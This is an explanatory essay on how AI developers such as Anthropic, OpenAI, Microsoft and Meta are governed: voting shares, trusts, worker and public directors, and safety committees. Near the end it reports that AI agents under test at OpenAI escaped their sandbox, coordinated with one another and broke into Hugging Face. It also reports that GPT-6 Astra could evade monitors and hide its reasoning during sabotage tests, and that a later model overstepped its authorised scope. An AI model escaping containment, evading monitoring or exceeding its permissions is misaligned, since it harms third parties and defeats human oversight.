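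Shareholders have tried to influence Microsoft's AI work through proposals instead. One in 2025 asked for a report on the company's human rights checks and won 26.3% of the votes cast for or against, and another asked for a report on AI tools for oil and gas production and won 8.75%. The human rights proposal is back for the 2026 meeting. Its supporters want Microsoft to assess whether customers such as armed forces are misusing its AI and cloud services. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), it was filed by a Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million in shares. The previous year's filers held $80 million.

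Another proposal for December would separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, both of which Satya Nadella holds. Separating them may matter more for safety than any report, since the chair usually strongly influences what the board discusses. The board opposes all four of the year's shareholder proposals.

Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reported that the company had agreed to let its investors keep making shareholder proposals even though the SEC was moving to end federal oversight of votes on them. The promise lasts only through 2027.

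### Letting outside shareholders approve the independent directors

Founders who already have extra votes are unlikely to give them up. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed a compromise that would leave the controller in charge of the company but give other shareholders a say over some of the directors who are supposed to watch the controller.

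A director at a controlled company can qualify as independent, with no job there and no business ties, and still owe her seat to the controller. If she opposes him, he can replace her at the next election. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that independent directors therefore have little reason to resist controllers and some reason to please them. They propose that boards include some "enhanced-independence directors" who are accountable to public investors. Those investors would determine or strongly influence whether these directors join the board or stay on it.

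These directors would have a special role only when the interests of the controller and other investors diverge sharply, for example if the company were buying another business that the controller owned. The controller would still set strategy, which usually includes deciding whether to release a model. This is sensible for protecting investors' money but leaves a gap on safety. A developer that adopted the proposal for safety reasons would also have to put these directors on its safety committee or require their consent to a release.

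Several countries already have rules of this kind, though they differ in how much they let outside shareholders do.

| Place | What outside shareholders can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Reject an independent director in a separate vote that excludes the controller | The controller can win a later vote |
| Italy | Elect at least one director from a list of their own | The other directors can outvote that person |
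| Hong Kong | Vote on independent directors with supervoting shares counted once | A founder with a large stake still has many votes |

The British rule dates from 2014 and covers companies in which somebody controls at least 30% of the votes. An independent director must win both a vote of all shareholders and a separate vote that excludes the controller. If the director loses the second vote, the company can hold another after 90 days in which all shareholders, including the controller, vote together. Outside shareholders can therefore embarrass a controller and delay the election of its candidate, but they can't prevent it if the controller persists.

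In Italy, shareholders vote for lists of candidates, and at least one seat goes to the most popular list unconnected with the winning one. This is better than a veto in one respect, because outside investors choose a director rather than only reject the controller's candidate. A single director can ask awkward questions and see the board's papers, but can't stop a release alone unless the company requires that director's consent.

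Hong Kong has let companies list with supervoting shares since 2018, with up to ten votes each. But when shareholders appoint or remove an independent director, each of these shares has only one vote. Suppose a founder holds 25% of a company in ten-vote shares and everybody else has ordinary shares. The founder has about 77% of the votes on most questions but 25% on independent directors. The other shareholders can outvote the founder on independent directors if they vote more than a third of their shares.

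The rule applies to MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with extra votes for its founder. MiniMax's outside shareholders therefore have more say over its independent directors than Meta's do, at least in law. But the company normally picks the candidates, so the founder may be able to keep critics off the ballot even without the power to force an ally onto the board.

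The Hong Kong rule would make a large difference at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg has less than 15% of the shares, so other investors could elect the independent directors and protect a safety committee member whom he wanted to remove. The rule would matter less at Anthropic, where the Trust already chooses most of the board and founders hold two of the remaining three seats. Only the last seat could go to an independent director, but outside investors would have enough votes under the rule to fill it.

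Outside investors sometimes want different things from insiders. Sister Susan Francois, one of the people behind the Microsoft proposal, said that 56% of non-insider investors in Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses, had voted for a human rights assessment at the company. The figure comes from a campaigner and concerns a vote on a report, not a board election, but it suggests that excluding insiders' votes can turn a minority into a majority.

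### Large stakes with almost no votes at Anthropic

Amazon owns about 14.7% of Anthropic and Alphabet about 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO: AMZN, GOOGL Take On Greater AI Risk-Reward*, which used the midpoint of the offering's price range. Each owns more of Anthropic than its seven founders combined, but neither company can vote for any director. Their Class N shares, a class mainly for strategic partners, carry no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon also has no board seat or board observer.

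Delaware law makes a narrow exception by giving a class of shares a separate vote on charter changes that would harm that class's own rights. For example, if Anthropic tried to take away the Class N shares' equal claim on profits, their holders could refuse. Class N shares make up roughly 44% of the company, so Amazon and Alphabet together hold nearly two thirds of the class and could probably block the change. This vote protects their investment, but it does not let them decide whether Anthropic releases a model or who sits on its safety and risk committee.

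Amazon also can't gain votes by selling its shares to a subsidiary because, according to NDTV Profit, Class N shares generally become Class A shares only when they pass to an unaffiliated third party. If Amazon sold all 1.92 billion of its shares to unaffiliated buyers, they would hold about 20% of the Class A shares, and so about 10% of general votes. The sale would dilute the votes of the other Class A holders, including the founders' personal votes, but not the Class F share's 50.1%.

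Amazon's stake could grow because it still holds notes that it can convert into shares. Converting all of them could have taken the stake to 23.8%, according to *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Russian trade site Sostav. An account of Anthropic's registration statement gave a 12% cap on Amazon's ownership. Amazon's 14.7% stake already exceeds that, so the companies have presumably changed the cap or measure it differently.

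These investors have influence without votes because Anthropic depends on them. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them. In return, Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching targets for computing capacity, which gives Anthropic an incentive to expand. Sales on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms also accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

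Anthropic acknowledged that relying on so few partners could "give rise to conflicts of interest" and affect its access to computing power, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If Amazon disliked a safety policy that reduced cloud sales, it could object as a supplier and lender, outside shareholder meetings.

Class N is awkward for supporters of strict one share, one vote. If every Anthropic share had one vote and the Trust and founders had no special shares, Amazon and Alphabet, which both build competing models, would together have 28% of the votes, more than twice the founders' share. If 80% of all shares voted, including all of theirs, the two companies would cast about 35% of the total. Supporters often defend the rule on behalf of savers, and pension funds would gain votes too, but these two competitors would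 have the largest say.

A less strict version would avoid this by keeping competitors' shares non-voting and giving all other shares equal votes. Anthropic already keeps competitors' shares non-voting, but it would have to give up the Class F share to make the other votes equal. It could either keep or dissolve the Trust.

### Whether shareholders would punish caution

The main objection to shareholder control is that most investors buy shares to make money, and safety can be expensive. If Microsoft's board held back a model for six months and the company's share price fell by 10%, investors might vote the cautious directors out. Directors who expect this may release the model to keep their seats. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at some cost to shareholders in the near term. People who bought shares after reading that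 warning knew of the risk, but they are still free to vote against directors who put the public purpose first.

Shareholders have a financial reason to avoid disasters that would ruin the company. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and much of the damage from a dangerous model might fall on others. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon argued that large diversified investors have a reason to care about such damage because they also own shares in the companies harmed. She was writing about climate change, but the argument also applies to AI. The state officials made a similar point when they described pension portfolios that span the whole economy.

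Suppose a release would raise a developer's value by *G* and reduce the combined value of all other listed companies by *H*. An investor who owns a fraction *a* of the developer and a fraction *b* of the other companies gains *aG* − *bH*. For an index fund, *a* and *b* are about equal, so the fund gains only if *G* is greater than *H*. For someone whose wealth is nearly all in the developer, *b* is close to zero, so that person gains whenever *G* is positive.

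For example, a new model might add $11 billion to Anthropic's value but help criminals break into banks and hospital chains, costing other listed companies $20 billion. A fund with 0.1% of every company would gain $11 million and lose $20 million, so it should want the directors to wait. An investor with 0.1% of Anthropic and nothing else would gain $11 million and should want them to go ahead.

Diversified investors also have less reason to worry about which developer wins. If Anthropic delays and customers move to Google, a fund that owns shares in both companies recovers some of its loss through Alphabet's shares, while a founder with most of his wealth in Anthropic does not. This is probably the best argument for giving such investors more votes at an AI developer, because fear of losing to a rival is one of the main pressures against delay. The argument is weaker if the customers go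 to OpenAI, whose shares an ordinary index fund can't yet buy.

The calculation has other weaknesses. It assumes that investors can estimate *H*, even though the developer's own staff may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. It also counts only harm that shows up in share prices. If a model let companies replace many workers quickly, profits might rise while the workers suffered, and an index fund would gain. And fund managers usually vote on behalf of the investors who bear the losses, and have their own reasons to avoid a fight with a company's management.

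Microsoft's shareholder votes fit both the objection and the reply. In 2025, about a quarter of the votes supported a proposal for a report on human rights checks, a large share for one that management opposed, but nearly three quarters were against it. Some of those investors may have thought that Microsoft was already doing enough. Voting against a report is also very different from dismissing a director for being careful. A more direct test would be an election in which investors decided whether to keep directors who had held back a profitable model.

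## A vote for employees, fund savers and the public

Shareholder elections leave out most of the people an AI developer could harm. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients have no say in choosing the directors who released it unless they own shares. Some people therefore think that those exposed to a company's risks should help choose its overseers, along with its owners. Few people would now accept a city where only landowners could vote, and the argument for widening the vote at AI developers is similar.

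Of the three groups, employees know the most about a developer's safety work. An engineer who ran a safety test may know that managers cut it short to meet a launch date, which an outside director might never learn. Savers with money in an index fund know much less, but they already own a small stake in Microsoft or Alphabet through the fund, and someone else votes those shares for them. Members of the public who neither work for the company nor own shares can claim a vote only because its decisions affect them.

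### Anthropic's Class E shares

Anthropic employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which do not give them a vote for directors. The shares carry no economic rights and, according to NDTV Profit, allow a vote only on limited matters. The Trust fills most of the board, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the rest. Employees who own Class A shares can vote for those directors like any other investor.

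Class E holders can vote on only "a narrow set of issues", according to International Business Times. The most important of these for safety is whether to override the Trust. On thezvi's reading, the founders need the employees' support to do that. The power to refuse this support would be useful in a crisis, but it doesn't put anyone on the board who understands the company's safety tests.

One objection to employee votes is that employees are shareholders too. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to 20% of each person's shares and no more than $2 million. Anyone who sold the full $2 million therefore owned at least $10 million in shares and kept at least $8 million. The offer valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, compared with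 roughly $1.1 trillion after it listed in November 2026. An employee with $20 million in stock would lose $200,000 if a delayed launch lowered the share price by 1%, so the people who know most about a danger may also stand to lose a lot of money if the release is delayed.

Anthropic's formula for Class E partly addresses this. thezvi reports that the votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. Employees who have promised to give their shares away would personally lose less if the share price fell, although they may still want their chosen charities to get as much as possible.

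The formula also favours early employees, who have usually received the most stock. If an engineer who joined in 2021 has pledged 500,000 shares and a safety researcher who joined last year has pledged 5,000, the engineer has 100 times as many votes. Setting votes by the square root of each pledge would cut the ratio to ten to one. One vote per person would make the two equal, but it would also give an equal vote to each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, most of whom probably don't work on safety.

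Class E disappears at the same time as the founders' share, after most of the founders have left. This makes sense if the employees' votes are meant to restrain the founders. But if they are meant to make use of what employees know, employees would need them just as much under the Trust.

Giving staff a vote might not make a developer more cautious, because employees may be loyal to the chief executive, as most of OpenAI's were in 2023, or disagree among themselves. Even so, a single director elected by employees in a secret ballot would be worth having. That director could read the board's papers and tell the other directors when a reassuring report left something out, but would need protection from dismissal by the managers under review.

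### Worker-elected directors in Germany

Employees in Germany have elected company directors for decades. Large German corporations have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the managers. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 workers, and half of it at those with more than 2,000. At companies above the higher threshold, the shareholders' representatives can ultimately choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties. Anthropic would be well above that threshold if all its staff worked in Germany.

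*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, studies worker directors by comparing German stock corporations founded before and after a reform in August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the supervisory board. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most existing ones had to keep their worker directors. A company founded in July 1994 could therefore have worker directors while a very similar one founded in September did not. Simply comparing companies with and without worker directors would be misleading, since those with them tend to be larger.

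Jäger and colleagues compared companies founded before and after that date. They also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, because older companies might differ from younger ones for other reasons.

Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker. One standard theory predicts the opposite, that owners will invest less when workers gain power because workers may demand a larger part of the returns. The companies with worker directors also outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled labour. Their workers did not get a larger share of the company's gains through higher wages, and worker directors had no clear effect on profitability.

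Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid had reached a less favourable result in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), finding that German companies where workers had half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those where workers had a third. Companies with equal representation are also bigger, so size may explain some of the gap. The two studies are compatible, because investors might accept worker directors as a minority but dislike them once they could nearly control the board.

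Neither study shows whether worker directors make a company safer. The 1994 reform affected small corporations, and a worker director at a small manufacturer rarely has to decide whether a product could help someone attack a hospital. More investment would also have drawbacks at an AI developer, where it might buy more chips and speed up the work that worries people. The evidence is more useful against the claim that investors would refuse to fund a company with employee directors, since they apparently kept investing, at least under a one-third mandate.

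U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that did not become law, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. On a seven-member board like Anthropic's, that would be at least three seats. If the Trust kept its four seats, the founders could no longer elect anyone with their 50.1%.

### Assemblies of fund savers

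Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in a summary for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that many savers don't realise they own part of the companies they complain about, and that their votes could stop those companies behaving badly. At present, fund managers usually cast those votes. Hart, Landemore and Zingales calculate in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (2026) that Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together own about 22% of the median company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and cast about 29% of the votes at its meetings.

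The three firms voted the same way on only 31% of a hundred environmental and social resolutions at large companies between 2021 and 2023. Vanguard opposed 72% of them and State Street 28%. Managers sometimes say they have no discretion because their duty is simply to maximise returns. Hart and colleagues think values must have influenced those votes, and they ask whose values a manager should use.

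They also answer Milton Friedman's argument that a company should make as much money as it can and let shareholders give their own money to good causes. His argument works for charitable donations, which a shareholder can make as easily as a company, but it fails when preventing harm costs less than repairing it, as with pollution. It seems to fail for dangerous models too, since no shareholder can use a dividend to recover a model that criminals have copied.

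Hart and colleagues propose an "investor assembly", a group of savers drawn by lot who would decide or recommend how a fund votes. The idea comes from citizens' assemblies, which governments have convened on subjects such as abortion and climate policy. The Wheeler Institute's *Democratising Corporate Governance* presents the investor assembly as a way to narrow the gap between what investors want and what companies do.

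*How To Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes a process in which a fund would first let any investor opt out and use pass-through voting instead. Everyone else would get lottery tickets in proportion to their investment. The fund would draw perhaps 150 tickets and replace anyone who declined with a similar investor. It would pay the investors who took part for their time and expenses, and each would have one vote.

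A saver with $100,000 in a $1 trillion fund would have about a 1 in 67,000 chance of joining the assembly, while a saver with $10 million would have about a 1 in 670 chance. Members would be equals once inside, but the people who owned 60% of the fund's money would get 60% of the places on average. The lottery therefore favors people with more money in the fund, unless the fund adjusts the sample to give small savers more places.

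A sample of 150 can also misrepresent investors' views on a close question. If investors with 55% of the money wanted a developer to delay a model, a purely random assembly would still start without a majority for delay about one time in eight. With 60% in favour, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Discussion might then change members' minds, which Hart and colleagues want because most savers haven't thought about these questions before.

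Someone who owns shares in 500 companies through a fund has almost no chance of changing any vote, so studying the proposals would be a waste of time. Hart and colleagues call this "rational apathy" and blame it for the weak response to pass-through voting, which only 2% of small investors used when Vanguard offered it to them. They also reject having savers elect representatives, because they expect most investors to ignore the campaigns. An assembly member, by contrast, has one of 150 votes and gets briefing papers, access to experts and time to discuss the question in small groups.

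This is a fairly good answer to the objection that lay voters lack knowledge. A member wouldn't have to know how to test a model for cyber capability, just as a juror doesn't have to know how to perform an autopsy. But jurors hear from two opposing sides. If only the developer has the test results, an assembly could discuss them for a week and still miss what the developer left out.

An assembly needs less expertise to give broad instructions. It could, for example, tell a fund to vote against the chair of any safety committee that approves a release over the documented objections of the company's safety staff. The fund could apply that rule to Microsoft or Alphabet without asking 150 people to judge each candidate. This would extend the proposal by Hart and colleagues, which gives the assembly environmental, social and political questions rather than ordinary board elections.

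Under the proposal, each assembly would serve a fund or a whole family of funds, since one for each S&P 500 company would mean 500 a year. A shared assembly could also consider the damage that one company does to others in the same portfolio. If an assembly cost $2 million for pay, travel, staff and experts, a saver with $100,000 in a $1 trillion fund would pay about 20 cents.

Whoever runs the assembly could gain considerable power over it. Hart and colleagues criticise pass-through voting because managers draw up the list of voting policies, and deciding which options are on the list can matter more than choosing from it. A manager who picked the assembly's questions and experts would have a similar advantage. Hart and colleagues acknowledge the risk of capture but argue that careful design can contain it and that the alternatives are worse. An independent organiser would help, but whoever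 appointed the organiser could also gain influence over the assembly.

A trial with a 50-member assembly at a Dutch pension fund for retail workers suggests the basic process is workable. Hart and colleagues credit Emmeline Cooper and Rob Bauer with pioneering the idea there. An American fund could start with an assembly that only gave advice, which would be easier to introduce, although the fund could also ignore it more easily.

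*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) calls investor assemblies "intriguing" but proposes AI systems as representatives instead. These systems could consider far more company votes than 150 people meeting for a few weekends. But if they ran on a model from Google or OpenAI, a developer's own model would be voting on who should supervise developers, a conflict of interest that an assembly of people avoids.

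Even a well-run assembly could do little at a company controlled by its founder. A few large funds can decide whether a director wins at Microsoft, but Mark Zuckerberg would outvote them at Meta. At Anthropic, the funds could control only their part of the Class A vote.

### Seats for the public

The lottery excludes people with no savings. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 raised the question of how such people should take part in the company's governance. That April, OpenAI appointed a commission to advise on the future of its nonprofit, under Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors. The commission reported in July that AI was too consequential for a corporation alone to govern, and wanted the public to be more involved in the nonprofit's work. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities and community groups, pressed the state's attorney general to ensure that the nonprofit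 was independent of the business.

Soon after the commission reported, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, but it gave them no vote. The attorneys general's conditions reserved no seat for a public nominee, and none of the three people who joined the Foundation's board in 2026 came from a community group. The commission process gave outsiders a hearing, but OpenAI had chosen the commission's members and was free to ignore their advice.

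Governments could choose public directors instead, as the United States has done. Under a 1962 law, the president appointed three of the 15 directors of Comsat, a private satellite company. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, for years had five presidential appointees on its board of 18, but they did not prevent the accounting scandal that emerged in 2004. A minority of public directors can ask questions but can't make the other directors act on the answers. A government might also want AI developers to move faster, in which case its appointees would probably be less cautious than the founders.

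Anthropic has a pool of shares that could give the public a small vote. Lichtenberg reports that it put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. According to thezvi, Anthropic used this class so that the fund would not vote. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of general votes. If Anthropic exchanged the fund's shares for Class A shares, they would make up about a tenth of that class and give the fund roughly 5% of general votes. A randomly chosen panel of citizens could decide how to cast them. The panel couldn't outvote the founders, but its votes would show what a group of ordinary people thought of the directors after studying their record.

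A seat on the Trust would carry more power, because the trustees elect most of the board. In October 2026 the Trust added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. His appointment brought the Trust back to four members, with one seat empty. Nobody outside the company and the Trust had a vote on any of the four.

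The trustees could offer the fifth place to a public nominee without creating a new share class. For example, a panel of citizens drawn by lot could interview six candidates with experience in AI safety and recommend one. The panel would have to judge the candidates' competence and independence, which is easier than judging an AI model. An outside body would have to draw up the shortlist, because Anthropic could leave out its toughest critics. The trustees would have to promise to accept the panel's choice and to keep that person on, since the other four could otherwise drop a troublesome colleague after a year.

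## Whether the power to appoint directors gives control over safety decisions

Every proposal for filling these seats, from a founder's extra votes to a panel of citizens, assumes that the people in them shape what the company does. There isn't much evidence to test this assumption. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he was back within days. The public record of what Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have done since then is patchy. Charities in northern Europe have controlled large companies for decades, but mostly ones that make products such as beer and medicine.

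### OpenAI in November 2023

A charity's board ran OpenAI in 2023 and chose its own members, so Microsoft, the staff and the public had no vote on who joined. The board had nine directors at the start of the year. Three had left by the summer, and the others could not agree on replacements, according to the New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023). The six who remained were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

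On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. Four votes are a majority on a board of six but not on a board of nine, so the vacancies made the dismissal possible. Sutskever more or less confirmed this in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying he had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him.

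The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave almost no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. By Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI group and told interviewers that OpenAI's governance had to change. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned. The employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

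Neither Microsoft nor the staff could remove a director, so Altman had to negotiate with the outside directors who had voted him out. Late on 21 November they agreed on a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and accepted an investigation into what had happened. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer on the board, and Altman had regained his seat by March 2024.

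The old directors' legal power meant that nobody could form a new board without their agreement. But the change of chief executive they had wanted lasted less than five days.

### Why the dismissal did not last

One explanation is that the board's formal power could not have been enough, because almost everything valuable at OpenAI could move to Microsoft. Microsoft supplied the computers and already had a licence to much of the technology. If nine tenths of the staff had joined Microsoft, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any engineers. On this view, a better-organised board would also have lost, though it would have taken longer.

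Others blame the directors. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but in a hurry, and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. The directors also had no permanent successor ready. Their interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon supported Altman's return, so after two days they replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

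Toner defended the secrecy on the podcast *The TED AI Show* (2024). She said the directors were sure that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board could not prepare properly to dismiss Altman without alerting him.

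Former directors again criticised Altman's honesty under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was needed. David Schizer, a law professor testifying as an expert on nonprofit boards, said that no board could accept such conduct if it had happened, Piedmont Exedra reported. He also said a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict concerned Musk's claims against the company, not whether the 2023 board was right to dismiss Altman.

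Poor preparation probably explains why the directors lost so quickly, but they might have lost even with better preparation. A full statement of reasons might have kept some employees on their side, but Nadella could have made the same offer, and the share sale would still have depended on the company being stable.

The episode is also a limited test of whether directors can control safety decisions. WilmerHale found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, though Toner's account of the safety processes suggests that distrust and safety concerns were hard to separate. Still, the board never ordered OpenAI to hold back a model. Staff would have found such an order much easier to accept than a new chief executive, and most of them might have obeyed it.

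### What Anthropic's Trust is known to have done

The Trust's documented actions are mostly appointments of trustees and directors. Whether those directors have changed a safety decision is much harder to establish.

The best case study is Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures were not in place. Version 2 of the policy, adopted in 2024, let the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Trust before acting. The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust.

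So under the policy's terms, the directors had to approve the rewrite and the trustees had a right to comment first. The Trust's formal role in the decision was therefore advisory, apart from its choice of directors. The terms don't show how any director voted or what the trustees advised.

*The Trust*, an anonymous web page that is unreliable on names, dates the Trust's board majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan became a director, seven weeks after the rewrite. If the date is right, directors chosen by the Trust made up at most half of the board in February. They could not have passed anything alone, though they might have been able to block the change. The page treats the order of events as the most important point, because the pledge was dropped before the Trust had its majority. But the Trust was partly responsible for the delay, because it had been slow to fill seats it was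 already entitled to.

Dario Amodei defended the rewrite in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises his argument. Amodei thinks that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the US military over restrictions on its models.

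Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Either way, they are better evidence about Anthropic's managers than about the Trust, because a director would have voted with Amodei on every one whether they agreed with him or were afraid to disagree.

Criticism of Anthropic grew before its listing. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic", which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that suited it, and racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control.

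Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said Anthropic was advertising this race to investors as a competitive advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The statement's signatories included Oliver Hart, the economist who wants savers to vote on companies' conduct, and Igor Babuschkin, whose judgement should be treated with some caution because he co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. However, the statement was supported both by people who want AI to go faster and by people who want it to slow down.

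Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. The next day, Amodei promised in a message marking the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and not to bend to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reported. He also said the money from the offering would strengthen the company's resolve.

That promise is broader than a policy clause but easier to reinterpret, because Amodei and his colleagues decide how much time is necessary. If the trustees thought he had broken it, they would have to act through the directors, and one director may be harder to remove than the prospectus's general wording suggests. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a compiled account of the filing, the Trust needs the nominating committee's consent even to remove the seventh director. Stavros Gadinis,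 a Berkeley law professor quoted in the account, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a harsher view, arguing that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. The removal of the pause pledge is consistent with both this theory and Amodei's. We would need to know whether anyone in a safety-relevant position objected, and what happened next, to choose between them.

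### OpenAI's safety committee and the Astra models

There is better evidence for OpenAI's committee because its chair has testified about it. The committee began in May 2024 with four directors, including Altman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced it just as the company began training a new model. Altman has since left the committee, which now has the right to hold back releases.

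Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said in November 2025 that the attorneys general's agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). He would not say whether the committee had ever held back a model. Six months later, at the Musk trial, he testified that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He also said there had been no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain.

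This is the strongest evidence that a safety-relevant seat at an AI developer has changed what the company did. But OpenAI's managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept, such as a week to repeat a test. Kolter did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

The committee's part in the events of summer 2026 is less clear. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that agents were communicating with one another. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and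 resumed testing three days later.

Employees made all of these decisions within a few weeks, and none was a decision to release a model. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. That oversight is useful, but a veto over releases does little to prevent harm that happens while a model is still being tested.

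OpenAI then had to decide what to do with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some training for two weeks, added new safeguards, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. The company released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that Astra was better than the previous model at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

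OpenAI argued that Astra behaved better overall and that it had added more monitoring. The committee exists to answer questions like whether that makes up for a model that is harder to monitor. Neither document mentions the committee, so it may have approved the release readily, asked for the extra monitoring, or had little to do with it. Paul Christiano, the director with the most technical knowledge of the problem, joined on 9 September, six days after the release. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, suggests that his appointment was partly a public relations move during the uproar over safety.

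Three weeks later OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. That report doesn't mention the committee either. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for what he calls a seemingly unilateral decision, but thinks a private company should not be the one to make it.

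A committee can influence a decision without taking part in it if others act on how they expect it to respond. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, a phrase from Carl Friedrich. If Jain's team expected the committee to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, it had good reason to withdraw the model first, and the committee's veto power would have affected the outcome without a vote. But a safety team with high standards would have made the same announcement even if the committee was idle, so the announcement doesn't show whether the committee had any influence.

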